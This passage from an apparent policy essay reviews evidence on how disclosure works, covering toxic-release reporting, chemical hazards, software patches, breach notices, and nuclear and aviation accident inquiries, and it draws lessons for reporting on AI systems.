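The EPA first released the inventory in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined whether it gave journalists and investors new information. He used an event study, which estimates a share's normal return on a given day from its usual relation to the market, then subtracts that from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If a share that usually tracks the market falls by 0.5% on a day when the market rises by 0.2%, its abnormal return is −0.7%. Companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns on the day of the release, and lost $4.1 million in stock value on average. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it.

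Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, examined whether companies polluted less after their share prices fell. Those whose shares fell furthest on the day of disclosure later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. This fits the action cycle from the previous section, with investors as the users. But these companies may have cut more because they had the most waste to cut, or because they faced new regulations that investors knew about.

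Cohen later warned against reading too much into the link. In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001), he accepts that the inventory led companies to reduce emissions but says that nobody fully understands how. Several studies of spills and prosecutions suggest that a company's share price falls only by the amount investors expect it to pay in fines and cleanup, with no further drop for damage to its reputation. If the inventory worked the same way, publicity alone has little effect where nobody can make the company pay. An AI developer's share price might not fall after a test result is published if no fine or lawsuit is expected.

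Other evidence also suggests that law matters more than the stock market. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a California Law Review article, concludes from case studies that disclosure rules work best through legal mechanisms, and that persuasion and economic pressure do not drive the change. In the EPA proceedings, Kraft, Abel and Stephan cite a survey from the early 1990s in which plants most often gave regulatory compliance and employee health as their reasons for reducing releases. Their own analysis supports a role for local pressure, since states where more people belonged to conservation groups had a higher ratio of plants cutting releases to plants increasing them. This is only a correlation, and such states may differ in many other ways.

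### How much of the decline was real

Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, and supporters of the inventory have often credited disclosure for the whole decline. New technology, other regulations or changes in production could have caused some of it. Because the law took effect across the country at once, there was no similar group of plants outside it to use for comparison. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005), Bui observed that existing studies were mainly event studies of share prices, which cannot show how much of the decline disclosure caused.

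One way to address this is to compare chemicals within the same plant. When the EPA added chemicals to the list, plants had to start disclosing releases of those chemicals, but had already been disclosing others for years. If disclosure reduces pollution, releases of the new chemicals should fall faster. In slides from 2008, Bennear reports only limited evidence of this. The difference was usually not statistically significant, although a couple of industries showed a small improvement. The comparison could miss a real effect if a plant under pressure cleaned up everything at once, but it does not support the idea that disclosure alone caused a 45% fall.

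The figures may also be wrong, because companies report their own releases and often estimate them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the drops in measured concentrations. They also applied Benford's law, under which the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d) in many kinds of data that span a wide range. About 30% of numbers therefore begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Guessed or invented figures tend not to follow this pattern. The monitors' readings fitted a similar declining pattern, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not, which suggests that plants were reporting inaccurate estimates for those chemicals. The test can't distinguish carelessness from deceit.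 Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the reports on lead had become more accurate.

A plant's reported releases of a chemical can drop to zero when its actual releases have changed little, even if it reports truthfully. A plant must report a chemical only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 2,000, then uses 9,900 pounds the next year and releases 1,900. Its releases in the public record fall from 2,000 pounds to zero, although its actual releases fell by only 100 pounds.

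Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated the size of this error in Massachusetts, where state law also requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use and lets them explain why they have stopped reporting one. Up to 40% of the decline in reported releases there may have come from plants dropping below the thresholds. Rankings that sorted plants into quarters, from cleanest to dirtiest, may have been wrong up to 45% of the time. If the 40%, a worst case for one state, applied to the national decline, a reported fall from 100 to 55 would mean a true fall to 73, still a considerable improvement.

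AI laws that apply only above a threshold of computing power or revenue could create a similar illusion if developers keep some models just below the threshold. Massachusetts partly solved this problem for chemicals by collecting a second figure that showed whether a plant had stopped using a chemical or had only stopped reporting it.

Readers also have to work out what the inventory's numbers mean for them. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp point out in *Information Disclosure Policy* (2009) that the inventory reports pounds released, while the public wants to know about health risks. A plant that replaces a large quantity of a mild chemical with a small quantity of a very toxic one will look cleaner. Kraft and colleagues note that 50 of the 21,000 plants that reported in 1999 accounted for 31% of all releases, so the national total depends heavily on a few large sites, and most residents can learn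 little from it about the factory near them.

Information that reaches people directly may have a stronger effect. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water rules. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008) followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could use less direct methods, which gave the researchers a comparison group. The larger utilities reduced their violations by 30% to 44% as a result of the policy. Customers could not switch suppliers, so managers were presumably reacting to the prospect of complaints or the embarrassment of disclosing violations. However, the utilities do much of the testing themselves, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in what they recorded rather than in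 the water.

### The fire in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off about thirty tons of the ammonium nitrate stored there. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and 3 members of the public, and injured more than 260 people.

Reuters reported that week that the company had told a state agency it held 270 tons of ammonium nitrate in 2012. But the company had not told local responders about the potential hazards of storing it, according to Insurance Journal (2013), because the law did not require it to. A volunteer firefighter could not learn from the quantity alone that the substance may explode, or how far away to stand.

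The official investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), found that the firefighters knew the site's ammonia tanks were dangerous because the tanks had leaked before, but were not alert to the danger from the ammonium nitrate. Some of the depot's employees didn't know ammonium nitrate could explode, and many of those who did had learned it only from news of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The leading fire code advised crews to apply large volumes of water quickly unless the fire had reached "massive and uncontrollable proportions", but crews had to judge for themselves when that was.

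Firefighters in Bryan, Texas, about a hundred miles from West, had already dealt with the same hazard in 2009, when a welder accidentally heated a bin of ammonium nitrate. The crew learned what was burning, decided not to fight the fire and cleared the area, and more than 80,000 people evacuated. The building burned to the ground without an explosion, deaths or major injuries. Officials wrote a report on the lessons and shared it with the agencies involved, mostly in the surrounding area. The Board found no record that West's fire department had requested or received a copy.

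After the explosion in West, a Dallas television reporter filmed inside a depot in Athens, Texas, and revealed that it stored the same fertiliser. The Athens fire department inspected the depot repeatedly and made the owner remove materials that could contaminate the fertiliser. In April 2014, the state fire marshal's office visited the county to explain the hazard to the public. Eight weeks later the depot caught fire. The fire chief pulled his crew back, let the building burn and evacuated the surrounding blocks, and nobody was hurt.

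Three fires are too few to establish that knowledge of the hazard changed the outcome. Ammonium nitrate behaves unpredictably in a fire, and the precautions in Athens may have prevented an explosion. The Board says only that knowledge of the hazard "most likely" explains the decision to evacuate in Bryan. Still, the crews in Bryan and Athens, unlike the crew in West, knew why they should stay away. That knowledge reached Athens through journalists, officials and inspections long before the fire.

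Information can also fail to reach the people who need it. In 1988, explosives in trailers at a construction site in Kansas City, Missouri, killed six firefighters. The city issued permits for blasting, but its code did not require the engineer to tell the fire department about them. A water company could be just as badly informed about an AI system if the regulator received the developer's list of known failures but nobody was responsible for turning it into instructions for the control room. In West's case, the Board also found that fertiliser businesses could misread a farming exemption in the right-to-know law, and recommended that the EPA write guidance on it.

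### Worst-case scenarios and the reading room

The West firefighters needed more information about a chemical hazard, but the government had spent years restricting access to another kind of information, facilities' estimates of the harm an accident could do. Rules that followed from a 1990 law required about 15,000 facilities to estimate the consequences of their worst plausible accident, including how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA planned to put these scenarios online in 1999, but the Federal Bureau of Investigation and industry groups objected that terrorists could search a national database for the deadliest targets.

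Congress responded with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act of 1999. It exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year while the government weighed the dangers and benefits of publication. Under the rules that followed in 2000, the government put paper copies in at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors had to show identification and could take notes but not photocopies. They could see the scenarios for up to ten facilities a month, plus those for facilities near their home or workplace. Local officials could use the scenarios for emergency planning, but the law limited what they could pass on. People could use an online service to check whether an address might lie in a danger zone. Facilities also had to hold a public meeting about their scenarios, though small businesses could post a summary instead.

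The compromise treats local and national information differently because residents and the fire service mainly need to know about nearby plants, whereas a terrorist choosing among 15,000 targets would gain far more from the complete list. But the limit of ten records a month hinders journalists and researchers, who need many more to find out which companies run unusually dangerous plants. Nobody can weigh this harm against the benefit of preventing attacks that may never have been planned.

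The same division could work for AI in public services. Residents could learn about the AI agent used in their water supply without anyone publishing a national list of utilities that run a vulnerable version. Commercial secrets would need separate treatment. Cohen describes a company official who used public data on emissions and permits to reconstruct his own firm's production process to within a few percentage points.

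### Software flaws and deadlines

Unlike chemical plants, software provides researchers with a steady supply of similar events with exact dates. When someone finds a security flaw, the maker can write a patch, an update that repairs it, which users then have to install. Researchers can record when each flaw became public, when the patch came out and when attacks occurred.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, and from SecurityFocus, a security information service. They found that disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely, at any given moment, to release a patch for a flaw it had not yet patched. For example, if makers have a 4% chance of patching a flaw in any week, half of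 all flaws will still be unpatched after 17 weeks. If disclosure raises the weekly chance to 10%, half will be patched in less than seven weeks. Makers also responded faster to more severe flaws.

Disclosure may not reduce harm even when it speeds up patching, because attackers read the same notices. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, compared attacks on flaws that were secret, public without a patch, or public with one. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. After allowing for the passage of time, the researchers found that a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks, while a patch for a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks that then declined. The spike probably occurred because the patch revealed the flaw to attackers before slower users had installed the fix.

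The attack model from the previous section connects the two findings. If disclosure shortens the period of exposure by a factor of two and a half, attacks per week can rise by up to the same factor before attackers gain overall. This estimate of the benefit is generous, because a quicker patch shortens exposure by that much only if users install it promptly. Cause and effect are also somewhat uncertain, because the flaws people disclose early may differ from those they keep secret.

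Security researchers have largely settled on coordinated disclosure, the private warning and delayed publication described in the previous section. The finder publishes at the deadline even if there is no patch. The CERT Coordination Center has normally allowed 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Exceptions are possible for flaws that are unusually hard to repair or unusually dangerous.

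A closed AI model has an advantage over ordinary software because customers reach it through the developer's servers, so the developer can add a filter or withdraw a faulty version for everybody at once. But retraining a model is less certain to fix a flaw than correcting a line of code, and the model may still misbehave when a request changes slightly. Disclosure deadlines also depend on the person who finds a flaw being free to publish it. If only the developer's staff know about the flaw, the developer can take as long as it likes to fix it.

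### Notices to people whose data is stolen

Breach-notification laws are closer to the case of a utility whose AI supplier has discovered a fault. They require a company that loses personal data, such as bank details, to tell the people affected, who can then watch their accounts or block new credit in their name. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states passed their own over the next few years.

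Because the laws took effect at different times in different states, researchers could compare states with and without them. Suppose reports of identity theft fall from 100 to 90 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts a law, and from 80 to 76 in a state that doesn't. The first state's rate falls by 6 more, and researchers can attribute that difference to the law if the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti applied this reasoning to reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

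An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, had found no statistically significant effect, so the result depends on a few additional years. Many victims also never report the crime, and a notice may prompt some to do so, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. The estimate does not show whether the benefit came from people protecting their accounts or from companies protecting their data to avoid having to send notices. The difference matters for crisis response because fast notices are very useful if people protected themselves, but if companies improved their security, most of the benefit came from the prospect of having to send a notice, before any data went missing.

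The modest effect is plausible because criminals often get personal data in other ways, and many people who receive a notice do nothing. Operators in a utility's control room would have less reason to ignore a notice, since it would concern one product they run and give an instruction they could carry out immediately.

### Few companies and few accidents

Cohen argues that we can't assume one disclosure programme's success will carry over to another unless we understand how the first one worked. Researchers would also struggle to repeat these studies for frontier AI. Hamilton could average investors' reactions across many companies, so one firm's bad luck on the day had little effect on the result. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and some aren't publicly traded. Comparing states would also be difficult, because a developer that changes its model to comply with one state's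 law will probably sell the same model everywhere.

Serious accidents may be too rare to count. Suppose that N independent incidents happen in the years before a disclosure law, and that the law reduces the number by a proportion d over an equal period afterwards. The expected fall is d·N, while chance alone produces a typical variation of √((2 − d)·N) in the difference between the two periods. For the fall to be twice that variation, which is roughly the usual standard for statistical significance, N must be at least

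4(2 − d) ÷ d².

Detecting a reduction of 6.1%, as in the breach study, would require about 2,100 incidents before the law, and detecting a reduction of 40% would require 40. At five serious incidents a year, detecting even the larger reduction would take eight years of records before the law and eight after it, and developers would have replaced their models many times in that period. Counting near misses would provide a larger sample, but a disclosure law might lead companies to report more of them, which would make safety appear to get worse.

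Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals. In 2001, the EPA took up to 18 months to release the inventory data, according to Cohen. A chemical plant may still be running the same process after that long, but an AI customer could be using a different model from the one tested.

Far more organisations use AI than develop it, so the older study designs could be most useful for studying the users. Thousands of water companies and hospitals could run agents built on the same few models. A regulator could introduce direct notices about known failures in some regions first, as happened by accident with the breach laws, and compare how quickly operators in different regions disconnect a faulty agent in drills. Within a year or two, this could show whether a warning helps the people who receive it, though not whether disclosure makes developers more careful.

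## Accident histories from nuclear power and aviation

An official inquiry can trace a warning from the engineer who wrote it to the person who did not pass it on, so inquiries are good evidence of how knowledge fails to reach people, though not of how often this happens. Three nuclear accidents and two air crashes have left unusually full records of who knew an important fact, who did not, and whether knowing it would have made a difference.

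### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, opened to release pressure and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators saw the water level rising in the tank that regulates pressure and feared that the system would fill completely, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was soon above the water and overheating. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, concluded that the stuck valve would not have damaged the core if the operators had left the pumps running.

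Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had faced almost the same situation in September 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open, the water level misled them in the same way, and they too interfered with the emergency pumps. They were luckier, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they shut a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, investigated.

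An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in an internal memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, reached a similar conclusion and sent his analysis to the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee. None of them alerted the utilities. Valves had also stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company hadn't told its customers.

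This silence does not seem to have benefited anyone. The missing advice was to leave the emergency pumps on if pressure was falling, even if the water level in the tank was rising. It contained no trade secret and would not have helped a saboteur. A senior engineer at the company asked for clearer instructions 13 months before the accident, but another department questioned his advice and nobody settled the matter in time.

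More information of other kinds would not necessarily have helped the operators at Three Mile Island. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to pick out the important ones, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. Publishing safety research was not enough to ensure its use, either. A 1974 government study had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and could have the same consequences. The President's Commission found that the NRC had not used the study systematically when reviewing reactor designs.

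The evacuation advice went wrong for a different reason, a misunderstood radiation reading. On the third day, the plant's staff deliberately vented a tank, and radioactive gas escaped. A helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant's chimney. NRC staff in Maryland had just calculated that a release could produce the same level on the ground outside the plant. They took the reading as confirmation and recommended evacuation without checking where the helicopter had been. A county official told radio listeners that an evacuation might follow. Governor Richard Thornburgh, after speaking to the NRC's chairman, instead advised people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. A later telephone survey for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people left.

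The plant's staff knew that the venting was planned, but the governor's advisers had only a number without its context. The release was small. The President's Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped over the first month, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system. A direct line to someone in the control room would have helped the governor more than additional measurements.

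### Sharing experience between nuclear plants

In December 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share what they learned. Plants report unusual events to the institute. Its staff work out which events could happen at other plants, then send every plant an analysis and recommended actions. Inspection teams later visit the plants and check, among other things, whether managers have acted on the recommendations. This check would have exposed a failure like the one after Davis-Besse, when two organisations investigated an event but neither made sure other operators learned from it.

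The Institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that nuclear companies cooperate in this way because, after Three Mile Island, they believed one more serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to help the worst-run plant improve, and confidentiality made it easier for managers to be frank. AI developers might have a similar interest in each other's safety, but they compete for the same customers worldwide, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost little by telling each other about a faulty valve.

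Residents near a plant can read the event reports it must file with the NRC, but not the Institute's evaluations. Emergency shutdowns at American plants became much rarer over the following two decades. The Institute's contribution to this decline is uncertain because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period.

Even a well-organised exchange of information can fail if the recipients don't act on it. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant from the 1977 event, found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Other plants had reported leaks and corrosion of this kind, and the NRC had circulated warnings. An NRC task force later concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on this information.

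### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 had a flaw in its emergency shutdown system. Control rods slow a chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In the RBMK, the reactor type used at Chernobyl, most rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath them, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. If the operators then pressed the shutdown button, the graphite moved down and displaced this water, which sped up the reaction in the bottom of the core for a few seconds. The effect mattered most when many rods were fully raised, and on the night of the accident nearly all of them were.

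Engineers had discovered the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote to correct its own first report, the chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants, said he would change the design and recommended a limit on the number of fully raised rods. He never changed the design, the plants never adopted the limit, and people apparently forgot about it. Many experts believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

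The authorities were more secretive about an earlier accident in 1975, when a reactor of the same type near Leningrad released radioactive material after part of its fuel overheated. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. A government commission understood that the reactor's design was to blame and recommended a faster shutdown system, but the people running the other RBMK plants did not learn the real cause.

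After the Leningrad accident, Chernobyl's operators did receive a new rule. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that it required a shutdown if the reserve of control rods in the core fell below the equivalent of 15. Staff thought the rule was meant to help them keep power evenly spread through the core. Nothing in the documents explained that with too few rods inserted, the shutdown system could raise the reactor's power instead of cutting it. Dyatlov supervised the fatal test and had a strong motive to shift the blame, but the IAEA group also concluded that the operators didn't know why the limit was so important for safety. They also couldn't easily check the reserve, because the equipment that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each reading.

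People are more willing to bend a rule when they think it exists for convenience. An operator who knew that the emergency button could briefly accelerate the reaction would have had a strong reason to stop the test. A software supplier that tells a utility never to give its AI agent permissions beyond a certain level, without saying what happened when someone did, leaves the night operator similarly uninformed about the danger.

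Still, the defect may not have been decisive. The IAEA group could not establish what started the final power surge, and it identified other weaknesses that could have caused almost the same accident. It also remained critical of the operators, who changed the test procedure on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power level.

Secrecy also affected learning after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the accident almost entirely on the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and repeated it. But the Soviet scientists had also shared data on the state of the reactor. When some foreign analysts used these data to model the surge, they couldn't make it large enough, so they proposed the rods as another mechanism. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Outsiders could correct the official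 account because they had enough data to test it, which is an argument for giving independent researchers logs and measurements as well as an AI developer's conclusions.

Residents needed different information from the operators. The authorities began to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant, about 36 hours after the explosion. They made their first public announcement on the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Children in the contaminated regions kept drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation later counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or adolescents, and attributed a substantial fraction of them to this milk. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than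 1% remains after 56 days. If parents had promptly learned not to give their children fresh local milk for two months, they could have prevented much of the exposure without knowing how the reactor worked.

### Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 cut power to the reactor cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan had prepared a computer model called SPEEDI for this kind of emergency, which used weather data to forecast where radioactive material would travel. The model was supposed to use measurements of the release from the plant, but the system that supplied them had failed, so the operators of SPEEDI assumed a release of one unit an hour. The resulting maps could show that one village would receive ten times as much radioactive material as another, but not whether either was in danger.

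Government agencies received these forecasts every hour from the first afternoon, and could also request special ones. Before 3 a.m. on 15 March, the local emergency centre received a forecast that radiation would spread south of the plant during the morning and north-west in the evening. At 6:51 a.m., after the sound of an explosion at the plant, the nuclear regulator's emergency centre in Tokyo received a map of expected contamination to the north-west.

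Officials used the forecasts to decide where to send a monitoring team. A car to the north-west measured 330 microsieverts an hour that night. At that rate, a person outdoors would exceed the usual annual limit for a member of the public in about three hours. That same day, the mayor of Namie, a town near the plant, decided to send residents to the city of Nihonmatsu. According to the newspaper article *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*, the move took them north-west, and the government had not released the forecasts that might have warned them. An education ministry official later told a parliamentary inquiry that the ministry had passed forecasts to the US military on 14 March. The public saw the first map on 23 March. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said afterwards that officials had feared a panic.

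The inquiries disagree about whether the forecasts should have guided the evacuation. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from the cabinet's Investigation Committee, includes the handling of SPEEDI among the government's failures. The Diet's commission, usually the government's harshest critic, thought the forecasts were of limited use for deciding on evacuations and that Japan should improve its emergency measurements instead.

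In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Chino compared the forecasts with monitoring-post readings that the prefecture published in 2012. The forecasts followed the main movements of the radioactive clouds on 12, 15 and 16 March, usually with an error of one to three hours. They failed on two calm mornings, when the air had no definite direction. Chino concluded that the forecasts were accurate enough to help decide when people should shelter or leave, and that the map of 15 March came early enough for a precaution to be taken in the north-west.

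This seems persuasive about the accuracy of the maps but less so about evacuation decisions. Chino works for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor developed SPEEDI, and he knows in hindsight which releases mattered. The mayor of Namie would have received a series of maps showing different wind directions, without knowing when the next large release would come, and would have needed someone to interpret them. Yet he had almost no other information. The tsunami and power failures had put 23 of the prefecture's 24 monitoring posts out of action, according to *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, part of the cabinet committee's interim report. Even an uncertain forecast that the wind would turn north-west that evening might reasonably have led him to choose another route or leave earlier.

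Withholding the maps probably harmed trust more than health. The United Nations committee on radiation has found no health effects among Fukushima's residents that it could attribute directly to radiation. The evacuation itself was dangerous, and the Diet's commission counted at least 60 deaths among patients from hospitals and nursing homes by the end of March. The commission also found that only about a fifth of the residents of the plant's host town knew of the accident when the first evacuation order came. Many people therefore lacked an early, simple announcement as well as the forecasts. Some monitoring data from the first five days stayed unpublished until 3 June, too late to help anyone choose an evacuation route.

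### Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the same new aircraft model, less than five months apart, raise the question of what people should learn between a first accident and a second. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

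Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in its final report on the aircraft's design and certification, described how MCAS came to be left out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if that training proved necessary. In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to approve removing MCAS from the manual, and it agreed. The FAA staff who approved the removal did not know that Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Messages from later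 that year suggest that the chief technical pilot had not known either.

Others at Boeing had known since 2012 that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and that the pilot considered the result catastrophic. The FAA's guidance allowed designers to assume a response within four seconds, but Boeing did not give the agency this result. In 2017, Boeing also discovered that a warning light for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most of the MAX fleet. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash.

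In the week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for countering an unwanted nose-down movement, but neither document named the MCAS software. Boeing described it to airlines a few days later. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA did not publish the estimate, which became public a year later at a congressional hearing.

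It is unclear how much knowing about MCAS would have helped the pilots. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew and, by chance, a third pilot in the cockpit. The crew switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail and landed safely, though they had never heard of MCAS. Afterwards, they reported some faulty instruments but not the stall warning or the switches they had used, so the mechanics and the next crew had incomplete information. The Ethiopian pilots, who should have had the FAA's instructions, also switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the tail's adjustment wheel by hand. Simulator training would probably have helped more than an extra paragraph in a manual.

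Passengers who knew of the estimate of 15 crashes could have refused to board the aircraft, and airlines could have grounded it, as many airlines did within days of the second crash. Conditions were good for the action cycle from the theory of disclosure, because travellers often have a choice of flights and airlines watch their bookings closely. The FAA would have had to explain its assumptions, and some people would have avoided a plane that would have carried them safely. But publishing this estimate seems more likely to have prevented deaths through the decisions of ordinary people than publishing any other fact withheld in these accidents.

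### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation also has a successful system for sharing reports of near misses that depends on keeping some facts secret. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

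The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received well over a million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

Two protections make it worthwhile for pilots to report their own mistakes. Suppose a pilot accidentally strays from an assigned altitude, the penalty is a 60-day suspension, and the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out. Without them, a pilot who stayed silent would face three days of suspension on average, while one who sent the FAA a signed confession would face 60.

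| What the pilot does | Chance of a penalty | Average suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 5% | 3 days |
| Confesses to the FAA without protection | 100% | 60 days |
| Reports to NASA, with confidentiality only | 5% | 3 days |
| Reports to NASA, with confidentiality and a waived penalty | 0% | 0 days |

Confidentiality stops a report from making things worse for the pilot, but the waiver is what gives pilots a selfish reason to write one. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation but won't suspend the pilot, provided the pilot filed the report within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Without these limits, a reckless pilot could avoid suspension just by filing a report.

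NASA's analysts read each report and may call its author for details. If they see an urgent hazard, such as a misleading runway sign, they alert the FAA, the airport or whoever else can fix it. They then cut off the strip with the author's name and return it, which gives the author proof of reporting and leaves NASA with no name to reveal. They also remove the airline's name, since an airline that expected bad headlines might discourage its staff from reporting. Finally, they make dates and other identifying details less specific and add the report to a database that anyone can search.

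The arrangement that makes these reports candid also limits what the public can learn from them. Passengers can't find out which airline had the near miss, so they can't avoid it or press it to improve. Journalists can't check one side's account against another's. Once the identification strip is gone, even NASA can't go back to the reporter with a question that occurs to someone a year later. And because reporting is voluntary, the database can't give reliable incident rates, since a rise in reports may only mean that more pilots are willing to file them.

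NASA tried to measure the rates with a separate survey, in which interviewers questioned about 24,000 airline pilots between 2001 and 2004. When the Associated Press asked for the results, NASA refused, partly on the grounds that they could damage public confidence in the airlines. After objections in Congress, it released an edited version at the end of 2007. Withholding the totals to protect the industry from its customers' reactions is much harder to justify than removing pilots' names to protect sources of information.

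A report can also reach the public without making any difference. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an American captain complained through NASA's system that pilots were flying the MAX without adequate training or documentation. Newspapers drew attention to the complaint only after the second crash.

Kolt and colleagues want AI developers to report near misses too, but anonymity would be harder to provide. There are tens of thousands of airline pilots, so an unsigned report could come from almost any of them. If only five companies train frontier models, a description of a model's behaviour might identify the company, and perhaps the small team that worked on the model. Far more companies deploy AI agents, so their staff could stay anonymous more easily. A waiver would also need care. The one for pilots covers an individual's honest mistake, but one that covered every fault a company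 reported might protect decisions that its managers made deliberately.

### The problem of selecting disasters

In all four accident histories, somebody knew a fact that somebody else needed. These histories don't by themselves show that withholding such facts is dangerous, because investigators started with disasters. Nobody holds an inquiry when a company withholds a warning and nothing happens.

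An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose engineers have found 10,000 defects in various machines, told the operators about some of them and withheld the rest. Five of the defects caused accidents, and the engineers had withheld four of those five.

| | Withheld | Accidents among these | Passed on | Accidents among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 1 |
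| Second possibility | 8,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 1 |

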